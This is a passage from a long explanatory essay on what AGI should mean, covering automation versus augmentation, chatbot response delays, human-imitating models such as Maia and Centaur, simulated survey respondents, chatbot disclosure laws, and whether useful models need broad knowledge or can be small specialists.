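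He accepts some automation but argues that the incentives favour it too strongly. Researchers treat matching people as the natural test of success, managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new process, and American law taxes income from capital more lightly than income from labour.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's work can augment someone else's. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which made it less valuable to them but let many other people drive for a living. A machine that diagnosed illness as well as a doctor might similarly let nurses treat more patients themselves. On this view, who gains depends more on whose skill the machine replaces and who can then do the rest of the job than on whether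 an engineer set out to copy a human ability.

This is a strong reply for machines that automate some tasks and leave others, as most automation before AGI does. The new drivers benefited because the software could find the route but not drive the car. The reply weakens as coverage approaches 100 per cent, since a machine that can also drive leaves nothing for the newcomer to do. Brynjolfsson's warning therefore applies most clearly to AI that meets the broadest definitions of AGI.

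Testers have to include people in the test to measure augmentation. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. A tester might give nurses difficult cases with and without the AI and compare the results. The AI might help a great deal by spotting what a nurse had missed, even if it could not finish the case alone. It might also do well alone but add little to the nurse's work because its explanations were confusing.

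### AGI as no milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that crossing any general threshold would matter much. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. Observers of the first nuclear test could see at once that the bomb worked, and its military importance was immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan expect no such moment with AI, because a capable system affects the economy only gradually, as organisations adopt it. A hospital that buys one must reorganise its work, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

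Either kind of definition makes AGI hard to use as a milestone. If economists define it by large effects on the economy, they can identify it only in retrospect. Researchers can announce it promptly if they define it by capability, but a business or government learns little from the announcement about what to do next. Kapoor and Narayanan would pay more attention to how AI spreads through particular industries and what it changes there. Recht told Science News that he did not think it mattered whether current models were generally intelligent. The magazine suggested cost per task as a more useful measure, since a good tool that few can afford will have little effect.

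In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their view does not depend on AI falling short of expectations. They still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is another reason to distrust any single score. They advise reforming institutions and making society more resilient. A government that followed this advice might measure how quickly its hospitals could recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack, and it would not need a definition of AGI to do so.

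AI research is the hardest case for this view. A laboratory can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise, so a gain in capability could have large effects before most of the economy had adopted the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take this possibility seriously, though they do not assume that it would lead to superintelligence. It gives regulators a reason to watch for a threshold, but the relevant threshold would be how much AI research a system can do. A system might cross it while still unable to run a care home or pass for a person.

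*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) applies similar doubts to the research field. It argues that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, since people who use it may want different things. The field may also have settled on the goal through funding, fashion and luck, with little debate about its merits. The paper also warns of "generality debt", where developers can put off hard decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will be general. A company building a medical assistant, for instance, should say which patients it is meant to help and what counts as helping them. The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and give more communities and disciplines a say in choosing them. Researchers would then measure progress separately against each goal.

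Specific goals could bring back the narrowness that Goertzel and Legg adopted the term "AGI" to escape. The paper's advice allows breadth as a goal, but a researcher who pursued it would have to say what range of tasks the system should handle, and for whom.

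## Does useful AI need human limitations?

A test of whether a machine can pass for human rewards human weaknesses. Turing's imaginary machine got a sum wrong on purpose, and GPT-4.5 fooled most interrogators only when its prompt told it to act like a shy young person who used slang. Whether such weaknesses are useful outside the test depends on where they come from. Developers add some, such as typing errors or pauses before replies, just to make a machine seem human. A machine that learns from records of human behaviour can inherit others, including people's mistakes in reasoning. Forgetting and selective attention may come with any mind that has limited time and memory, whatever it is made of.

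For each kind of limit, we can ask whether an informed buyer would pay for it. The buyer has to be informed because a customer who mistakes a fake pause for thought might like it.

### The case against

Most software doesn't need human limitations. Nobody would buy a calculator that took half a minute over each sum and sometimes failed to carry a digit. Even short delays can do harm. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on this. In one, people preferred the faster of two web pages even when the content was identical. In another, an extra half-second per action led people to explore a dataset less broadly and notice less in it.

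Delays add up when a machine works alone. A coding agent might call its underlying model 500 times during one job. If each reply took nine seconds instead of two, the delays would add almost an hour to the job without improving the code.

Employers tolerate slowness and forgetfulness in workers only because they can't hire the person without the limits. They spend money on calculators, checklists and second signatures to reduce the damage.

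### Pauses and typing errors

Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot, Mildred, after customers complained that it answered unnaturally fast, according to *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch et al., 2022). The same team had reported in *Faster is Not Always Better* (2018) that delays made a chatbot seem more human and left users more satisfied. But Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2021), in *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that bought back used clothes for an American retailer, and found that customers liked it less when it replied at a human typing speed of 70 words a minute.

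Gnewuch and colleagues ran a laboratory study of 202 people to test their idea that experience with chatbots could explain the conflict. People who had never used a chatbot felt more human contact when it paused before replying, which made them keener to use it. Those who had used one before reacted the opposite way. If experience alone explained the conflict, demand for pauses would fade as people got used to chatbots.

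However, Tan and colleagues found in 2026 that delaying an AI's replies can improve how people rate them. They gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with help from GPT-4o, and held back the start of each reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20. Ratings for usefulness rose from 6.19 at two seconds to 6.44 at nine. The delay had no significant effect on trust or on how people used the assistant.

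Many participants seem to have valued what they thought the delay meant. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. That inference is sometimes fair, since some models do give more accurate answers when they reason for longer, but here it was false because the software was just holding back the reply. An informed buyer would pay for extra reasoning but not for a delay that doesn't improve the answer.

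The case for typing errors is even weaker. *Imperfectly Human* (2024) argues that errors, especially corrected ones, can make the typist seem human. But *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) cites an experiment in which people rated chatbots as less human when their replies contained typos.

Making a chatbot seem human can also hurt the company that uses it. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) reports experiments in which customers rated a company lower when a human-like chatbot failed to solve their problem than when a chatbot that wasn't human-like failed, apparently because they had expected more of the human-like one. When the chatbot solved the problem, being human-like made no difference to the rating. A company would therefore do better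 to spend its chatbot budget on solving problems than on making the chatbot seem human.

### Chess programs that make human mistakes

Chess players often want a machine that makes mistakes. Programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, and losing every time is neither fun nor instructive. Chess sites usually weaken a program by limiting how far ahead it can search.

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) showed in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that weakening a chess program does not make it play like a human. They took positions from online games and checked how often each program chose the human player's move. Versions of Stockfish, a leading program, matched between 33 and 41 per cent of moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, so a weakened Stockfish was not playing like a beginner.

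McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia to predict the move a person would make instead of finding the best one. They trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one for every 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900. The versions correctly predicted 46 to 53 per cent of moves, and each did best on players rated close to its own band. Maia was also better than the other programs at predicting serious mistakes. It chooses its moves without looking ahead, because even a little search made its predictions five to ten percentage points worse.

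Allie, a later chess program introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), learned to imitate people's moves, how long they think and when they resign. It searches for longer in positions where a person would think for longer. Against online opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average, a gap that gives the stronger player an expected score of about 57 per cent.

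*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a chess network made human mistakes depended on what it was trained to do. Maia-3, trained to predict human moves, matched 57.1 per cent of them, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original Maia on the same positions. The team also put the same network design into Leela, a program trained to win, which gained more than 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Maia-3's level of play can also be adjusted, because it takes the players' ratings as an input.

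McIlroy-Young and colleagues make a more serious argument for human limits. When AI approaches problems very differently from people, people may find it hard to learn from, or even dangerous to follow. Maia can help with this, but a tutor needs to understand a pupil's mistakes without sharing them. A player rated 1300 would benefit from a program that used Maia to predict the tempting blunder in a given position and Stockfish to find the right move. The program would have to play the blunder itself only if it were a sparring partner.

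### Centaur's predictions of human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, which extends this approach from chess to psychology. Centaur is Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on data from 160 psychological experiments. The data covered more than 60,000 people and ten million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play.

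Centaur gave a probability of about 64 per cent, as a geometric mean, to the choices made by people whose data it had not seen. Models that psychologists had built for particular tasks gave about 57 per cent, and Llama without the extra training gave 56 per cent. Centaur's scores on ordinary AI benchmarks stayed stable, so learning to predict people did not make it generally worse.

To try out an experiment before recruiting anyone, a researcher would need Centaur to behave like a participant from start to finish, with no real person's earlier choices to go on. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why good predictions do not guarantee this. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. People notice after several rounds and switch. A program that always predicted that a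 person would repeat their last choice would be right in most rounds, but if it played by itself, it would never switch.

Centaur had limits in Namazova and colleagues' tests, but they were often not human ones. When they let it play this game, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the old machine. It also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test with changing rules. In a third task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had used the same task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams looked at different features of its play, and similar scores can come from different strategies.

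*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) objects that Centaur only completes stories about people in experiments and that this will not lead to a general theory of the mind. That objection matters to psychologists, but a buyer who only needs accurate predictions of what people will do can ignore it.

### Simulated customers and survey respondents

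Companies already use language models in place of the people they would otherwise survey. They usually describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old woman in Ohio with a college degree, and ask it to answer as she would. They want the model to reproduce human quirks and inconsistencies, because an idealised customer would be a poor guide to real ones.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with real people's answers to an American survey of social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. It also tested the models against a simple table that gave the most common answer among real people who shared traits such as age, sex and education. On the American questions, the models at best matched the table's accuracy. On the international ones, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

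The models also stereotyped people. Political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in how much confidence Americans have in banks, but in one model's answers it explained about 67 per cent. Such errors could be expensive for a company that used the models to choose which group of customers to target. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the models would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

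*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why simulated people can look more accurate than they are. Suppose the average person rates coriander 60 out of 100, and one woman who hates it gives it 10. A model that predicts 58 for everybody will be close for most people, even though it doesn't distinguish her from anyone else. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and checked how well the models predicted the remaining differences. The predictions explained between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of that variation across four datasets, and using the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the model in all four.

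Most of the variation the models missed was stable. When people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 per cent of the variation in their departures from the average persisted. Giving the models longer descriptions of each person helped only a little. Training a model further on human answers made its answers vary almost as much as real ones, but made it worse at predicting who would give which answer.

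More capable models still have this problem. The largest models in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's study stereotyped at least as much as the smallest, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older GPT-4.1 on Ahn and colleagues' main measure. Newer models might do better, but these results give no reason to expect that from greater capability alone.

Models' answers can even be too thorough. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked survey participants how they wanted drone operators to handle their data. The typical human answer made one point in 12 words, while the typical language model answer made four points in 31 words. A drone company may want to know the one thing that comes to mind first, even if all four points might be sensible. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar work in which models answered "too consistently", and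 another study in which an ordinary statistical model matched the best simulated respondents.

Simulated respondents are still of some use because models can estimate average answers fairly well, which may be enough for a first draft of a questionnaire. But models don't reproduce human limits as realistically as people want.

### Forgetting and selective attention

Every machine has finite time and memory, so it cannot consider or store everything. Stockfish skips lines of play that it can show are irrelevant, so it can search the others more deeply. A limited memory may also help a machine learn, because a machine that cannot store every example has to look for a rule that covers them.

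This is the best argument that intelligence needs limits, but it does not show that the limits must be human. The chess engine Stockfish is very selective about which moves it examines, yet it plays unlike a person. A buyer of an AI legal assistant would want it to concentrate on the clauses that matter in a 300-page contract, and would be glad if it could also keep the whole document in view.

Forgetting is similar. A law firm might want its assistant to delete a client's file when the case closes, and a shop might want last year's prices gone. Both want control over what the machine keeps in memory. Human forgetting would not give them that, because people cannot forget on request, and they forget things they meant to remember.

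### Companions and the duty to disclose

Human limits ought to be most valuable in companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or romantic partners. A short pause might make the conversation feel more natural, at least to someone new to chatbots. But customers would probably want only some human limits. Few people would pay extra for a companion that forgot the death of a user's mother, even though some real friends would forget it.

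Legislators sometimes want AI to have a human limitation. A chatbot can keep a teenager talking all night, while a human friend eventually has to go to bed. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills to protect children online that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Such limits can end a conversation as tiredness does for people, although the chatbot's user may not want them.

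Other laws restrict how far a company can pass its product off as a person. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a clear notice that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, so a more convincing imitation is more likely to require the notice. One of the September bills, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", added protections for children. Operators must either determine every user's age or apply those protections to everyone, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (Focal News, 2026) reports that another California law will require large businesses to disclose their AI chatbots from 2027.

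The European Union's rule is broader. According to Chen (2026) in *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies since 2 August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the EU has put penalties for high-risk AI systems on hold, but that Article 50 is in effect.

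A chatbot can still pause before replying under these laws, and the pause may still make it seem more human. *Beyond Words* (2025) notes that delays had this effect even when people knew they were talking to a machine. But a customer-service chatbot in the EU has to disclose that it is a machine, so a company cannot lawfully build a business there on customers not knowing.

### Playing a limited person

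Maia, Centaur and simulated customers are useful as models of people, so they have to include human limits to be accurate. These examples don't show that useful AI in general needs those limits, since a calculator, a coding agent and a legal assistant are more useful without them.

These products matter to a definition based on task coverage because people already do similar work for pay. Medical schools hire actors to play patients so students can practise taking a history. An actor might play a man who mixes up his pills and leaves out his most important symptom. The job requires a good understanding of confused patients, and an actor who really was confused would do it badly. Afterwards, the actor may have to tell the student which question would have brought out the missing symptom.

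An AI that covered most paid work might therefore need to portray human limits when a job called for it. The survey experiments suggest that the models tested were not good at this, which is a gap in their abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of mental abilities already includes part of the missing skill under theory of mind, which a machine could have in full while still adding numbers without error.

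## Does useful AI need knowledge unrelated to its work?

A company that wants its Java code fixed has no obvious reason to pay for a model that knows art history. But to get full marks from Hendrycks and colleagues, a system must discuss contrapposto, the pose in which a standing figure rests its weight on one leg, in Greek and Roman sculpture. It must also know the main goals of the Congress of Vienna in 1815 and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. These items test general knowledge, one of the ten abilities on their list. General knowledge covers what most well-educated people know or have at least come across.

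Other items under the same heading are easier to defend than contrapposto. One is about what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and another is about whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Almost any employer would want a machine to know such things.

Someone who says AI needs broad knowledge might mean one of three things. The first is that a model gets better at Java if it also learns from text on other subjects. The second is that the finished model must still contain knowledge of those subjects when it is used. The third is that a machine without this knowledge shouldn't be called AGI. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a programmer may have learned to argue clearly by writing history essays and since forgotten all the history.

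### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to replace AGI with fast adaptation as the goal, think that the same AI should not both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry. They argue that a model has a limited number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and that its developer can afford only a limited amount of training. Whatever goes into an unrelated task is therefore unavailable for the main one. Spreading fixed resources over an endless list of tasks would leave almost nothing for each.

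Training a model on unrelated tasks can also make it worse at the work it is meant to do, which researchers call negative transfer. This happens because training adjusts the same parameters for every task, so an adjustment that improves one can make another worse. Goldfeder and colleagues add that this is a commercial disadvantage, because customers drop a model that costs too much or makes too many mistakes in the field they care about.

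Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its designers chose its architecture and training for that one purpose, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. AlphaFold shows that a specialized system can be the best tool for an important job, but predicting protein shapes is unusually self-contained. A Java programmer reads bug reports in English and works on software that calculates pensions or books hospital beds, so it is less clear which knowledge is unrelated to the work.

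Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can improve one another. They also accept that some large models avoid interference between tasks by sending each query to a particular subset of their parameters, and they count this as specialisation inside the model. This weakens the case against broad knowledge. If a single model can keep its knowledge of sculpture and Java in different parameters, it can know both and still count as specialised.

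### What No Free Lunch proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no method of search or learning does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose a lamp is either on or off each night for four nights, and a program is given the first three nights and predicts the fourth. There are 16 possible patterns. One program always predicts that the lamp will stay as it was on the third night, and another always predicts that it will change. Each of the eight possible three-night sequences can end in two ways, and a prediction matches only one of them, so both programs, and any cleverer one, are right for exactly eight of the 16 patterns.

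The first program would do better in most houses because it assumes that things usually stay as they are, and real lamps usually do. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a learner needs some such assumption, but the theorem doesn't specify how narrow it has to be. This one also holds for bank balances and the positions of parked cars.

The theorem averages over every possible world, however arbitrary, while all paid work takes place in one world, where tasks share languages, arithmetic, physical laws and human motives. The theorem applies to specialists too, since a Java model would do no better than guessing if every continuation of a program were equally likely. Finding out whether a narrow or broad model is better at real work therefore requires experiments.

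### Two specialists that general models overtook

Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, in March 2023. Slightly more than half of its training text was financial. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared the two models on several tasks. On a set of linked questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT 43 per cent. BloombergGPT remained slightly ahead at picking out the names of people, companies and places in financial documents.

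Programming contests provide a second case. OpenAI gave one of its reasoning models extra training in programming to make o1-ioi, named after the International Olympiad in Informatics. Its engineers also wrote special procedures for generating, grouping and choosing among candidate programs. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reported that this system scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 olympiad, around the middle of the human field. Without the special procedures, OpenAI's later general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with the same submission limit, enough for a gold medal.

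Neither comparison isolates the effect of broad knowledge. GPT-4 was probably much larger than BloombergGPT, and o3 had more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The two cases do show that a lead from specialisation can be brief. A company that spends a year building a specialist may find that the next general model does the same job better.

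### A small specialist with large teachers

Specialist models do better in more recent work. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with only 3 billion parameters, trained mainly for problems with checkable answers. The table compares it with another small model and three large ones on a school mathematics contest (AIME 2026), a set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

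| Model | Parameters | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not disclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker matched models hundreds of times its size in mathematics but fell well behind them on the science questions, which depend more on remembered facts. On new problems from programming contests held in April and May 2026, 123 of its 128 programs passed every hidden test on the first attempt, compared with 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 127 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

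Xu and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because reasoning can fit in a small model, while knowledge of many subjects needs a larger one. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-4B is almost as small as VibeThinker, yet it scored six points higher in science and ten points lower in mathematics. How developers train a small model evidently also affects what it does well.

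VibeThinker is a narrow model that came out of broad training. Xu and colleagues started with an existing model, then trained it on general conversation as well as mathematics, code and science. Stronger "teacher" models wrote several worked solutions to each problem, and VibeThinker learned from those that passed checks. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. In another form, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. Goedecke explains in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that this works so well because the small model learns which wrong answers were nearly right, whereas ordinary text shows it only which word came next.

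Distillation therefore supports the claim about training but not the claim about the finished model. A developer can pay once to train a teacher model with broad knowledge, then sell a student model that keeps only part of that knowledge.

Small models of this kind may suit AI agents, which break a job into many short steps. NVIDIA researchers argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that most of these steps are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool or putting a result into a fixed format. They would give those steps to small models and call a large one only when necessary. This could save a lot of money, but a person or a model has to recognise which steps are not routine.

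Skill in one field does not always transfer to closely related ones. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining* reports that language models did badly at algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages, although they seemed competent in familiar ones. The paper attributes this to models learning reasoning and knowledge together, and proposes first using artificial tasks to train them to reason. The result could also mean that models reason well only about things they know well, in which case separating reasoning from knowledge would leave little reasoning.

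### Taking a subject out of the training data

The most direct test of whether a subject matters is to remove it and train the model again. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They wanted to know whether developers could keep dangerous abilities out of a model, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using software to find medical passages and hide them word by word.

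The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam. On medical text, the largest one did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. But the largest filtered models showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about biology, the other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

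Biology is a demanding test because it overlaps so much with medicine. If a model can lose its medical knowledge and still answer biology questions, a model that writes Java probably doesn't need to know about contrapposto. Removing medicine did still weaken the models' biology somewhat. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead of individual words, the models became worse at predicting biological text for the same loss of medical knowledge, because the medical documents also contained useful biology.

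O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had found something similar in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using larger models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of documents from the main training set, to keep out biological knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use the missing information when given it in the prompt, which is relevant to whether models could look facts up instead of learning them in training.

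These experiments removed one subject from a broad collection, whereas a developer who kept only Java would remove far more. Suppose that each of 50 subjects adds 0.2 percentage points to a model's accuracy on Java problems. Removing any one of them would make no visible difference in an experiment of this size, but removing all 50 would lower accuracy by ten points. The models were also weak by current standards, and multiple-choice exams may not reveal a loss that would show up in a week of difficult debugging.

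### What it costs to store a fact

If broad knowledge brings only small benefits, it matters how much of a model's capacity that knowledge takes up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work, and trained models of various sizes on the biographies. Because they had generated the facts at random, they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained.

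After enough training, the models stored about two bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together.

A single fact takes up very little of a model's capacity. The year a university opened takes about nine bits if it could be any of roughly 500 years, because nine yes-or-no questions can distinguish 512 possibilities. At two bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model has room for more than 1.5 billion such dates. If a decent knowledge of art history consists of 100,000 facts of 100 bits each, it would take 10 million bits, which would occupy 5 million parameters, or 0.07 per cent of the model.

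Each fact also has to appear about 1,000 times in training for the model to store it this efficiently. If stating a fact takes 20 tokens (words or parts of words), the art history would take up 2 billion tokens of training text. That is a little over 0.01 per cent of the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3, so leaving out art history alone would save little.

The savings in model size come from leaving out nearly all factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) tested models of publicly known size on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-known researchers. Size explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores across 93 models. Among models of equal size, newer ones scored no higher than older ones, although developers have become much better at fitting reasoning into small models.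 Developers can improve how a model solves equations, but a model can't work out from general principles when a particular bridge opened, so it has to store the date.

Unrelated material may also crowd out useful knowledge. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) predicts that a model with a fixed amount of memory will recall each fact less reliably as the number of independent facts grows. Allen-Zhu and Li found a severe version of this effect when seven eighths of the training text was junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, their models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the loss shrank to a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful passages with a special label, much like putting a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.

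Extra facts need not slow a model down much either. Goedecke asks why a model should run through the order of the kings of England to find the most important email in an inbox. But a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters idle for any given word. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used under 9 per cent of its parameters at a time, and its capacity for facts was only 1.3 times smaller than a standard model's. The whole model still had to fit in the computer's memory, which is a serious obstacle on a phone but a minor one in a data centre.

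### The cognitive core

Some researchers would keep a model's reasoning and move most of its facts elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, calls the result the "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* briefly describes it as a model of a few billion parameters "that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum essay published a few weeks before Karpathy used the name, proposed much the same thing, with tools to supply whatever the reasoner lacked.

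In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that training on internet text both fills a model with facts and builds general procedures for solving problems. He said of the facts, "You don't need or want the knowledge." He compared what a model remembers from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and text supplied with the question to working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better when it is given the relevant chapter than when it relies on its training.

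Karpathy's more surprising claim is that knowledge hinders models. A model can learn to recite a random string after seeing it once or twice, and he thinks such a good memory makes models rely too much on what they remember and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. Willison (2025) quotes his example of coding models that kept misunderstanding nanochat, an unusual piece of software Karpathy had written, because they remembered the typical ways of doing things.

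The nanochat example is good evidence that memory can mislead a model, but it doesn't support the case against unrelated knowledge. The models were misled by memories of other people's code, which is directly relevant to the job, so removing their knowledge of art history would not have helped. Removing their knowledge of typical code might have made things worse, since a programmer has to know the usual method to notice when someone has departed from it.

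Goedecke likes the idea of a core small enough to run on a phone, but doubts that it could still reason without facts. People learn a technique from particular cases, and only later apply it generally. If a model's technique depends on its memory of such cases, erasing them would erase the technique too. He also mentions research by Anthropic in which small models had an internal pattern for "dog", while larger ones also had patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". Good reasoning may need those broader ideas, and they may not fit in a small model.

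VibeThinker partly resolves this doubt by showing that a 3-billion-parameter model can reason very well about contest mathematics. However, contest problems contain nearly all the information needed to solve them, while a pension system doesn't come with a complete statement of its rules, let alone the reasons for them.

Karpathy told Patel that a model should keep some basic curriculum, because it cannot think properly if it has to look everything up, and that only esoteric knowledge should go. So he and Goedecke disagree mainly about how much to keep. A model would presumably lose its knowledge of contrapposto and still know what happens when a bottle is dropped on concrete, while the Congress of Vienna might be kept or removed.

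### Problems that nobody listed in advance

The usual reply to all this is that jobs throw up problems nobody foresaw, so an employer cannot tell beforehand which knowledge is unrelated.

Suppose an archive puts letters from the time of the Congress of Vienna online. Its Java program sorts them by date, but the letters from St Petersburg appear 12 days too early. The code looks correct, but Russia still used the Julian calendar in 1815, which was 12 days behind the calendar used in Vienna. Whoever fixes the program needs to know some history to find the cause, even though correcting the dates takes only a few lines of Java.

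A model with a search engine could look up the Russian calendar in a second, but only if it suspected that the calendar was the problem. This is the main weakness of relying on search. Someone who has heard once that countries changed calendars at different times can look up the dates, but someone who hasn't may spend the afternoon checking the sorting code. To recognise when a subject is relevant, a model needs only a faint knowledge of it, which takes far less storage than the details. It does need that faint knowledge of many subjects.

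Such cases are rare in any one job but become frequent over many jobs. If one repair in 50 depended on some fact from outside programming, a model that made 50 repairs a day would need such a fact about once a day, and usually a different one each time.

Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that a fast learner will pick up what it lacks when it needs to. That works if reading a page is enough, as it often was for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but less well if the model needs to understand the subject in depth. Those models had not fully recovered the missing knowledge even after training on 300 million tokens about it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted that result, and *DETER* (2026) describes a method meant to make removed knowledge even harder to relearn. An employer whose business might change would want a model that can easily learn what it lacks.

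The reply does not justify storing everything. Some facts are so unlikely to matter that they aren't worth even a few bits of storage, and a company can find out roughly where to stop. It could give last year's repairs to both a large general model and a small specialized one, then check which repairs only the general model completed. If there were three in 10,000 and none was urgent, the specialized model would be the better purchase. A hospital with the same numbers might choose the general model if one of the three cases had involved the dose of a drug.

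### Whether a definition should ask for it

An employer's decision about one job does not determine what AGI should mean. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to describe a machine with the range of a well-educated adult. Someone who knew only Java would not meet that standard, so testing general knowledge is reasonable.

Their choice of items is harder to defend. They acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. A well-educated Indonesian might know much more about the Bandung Conference of 1955, where Asian and African states met to discuss cooperation, than about the Congress of Vienna. That person would lose marks despite having the ability the test is supposed to measure. A fairer test would let people from many countries choose the items, or give credit for any comparable body of knowledge.

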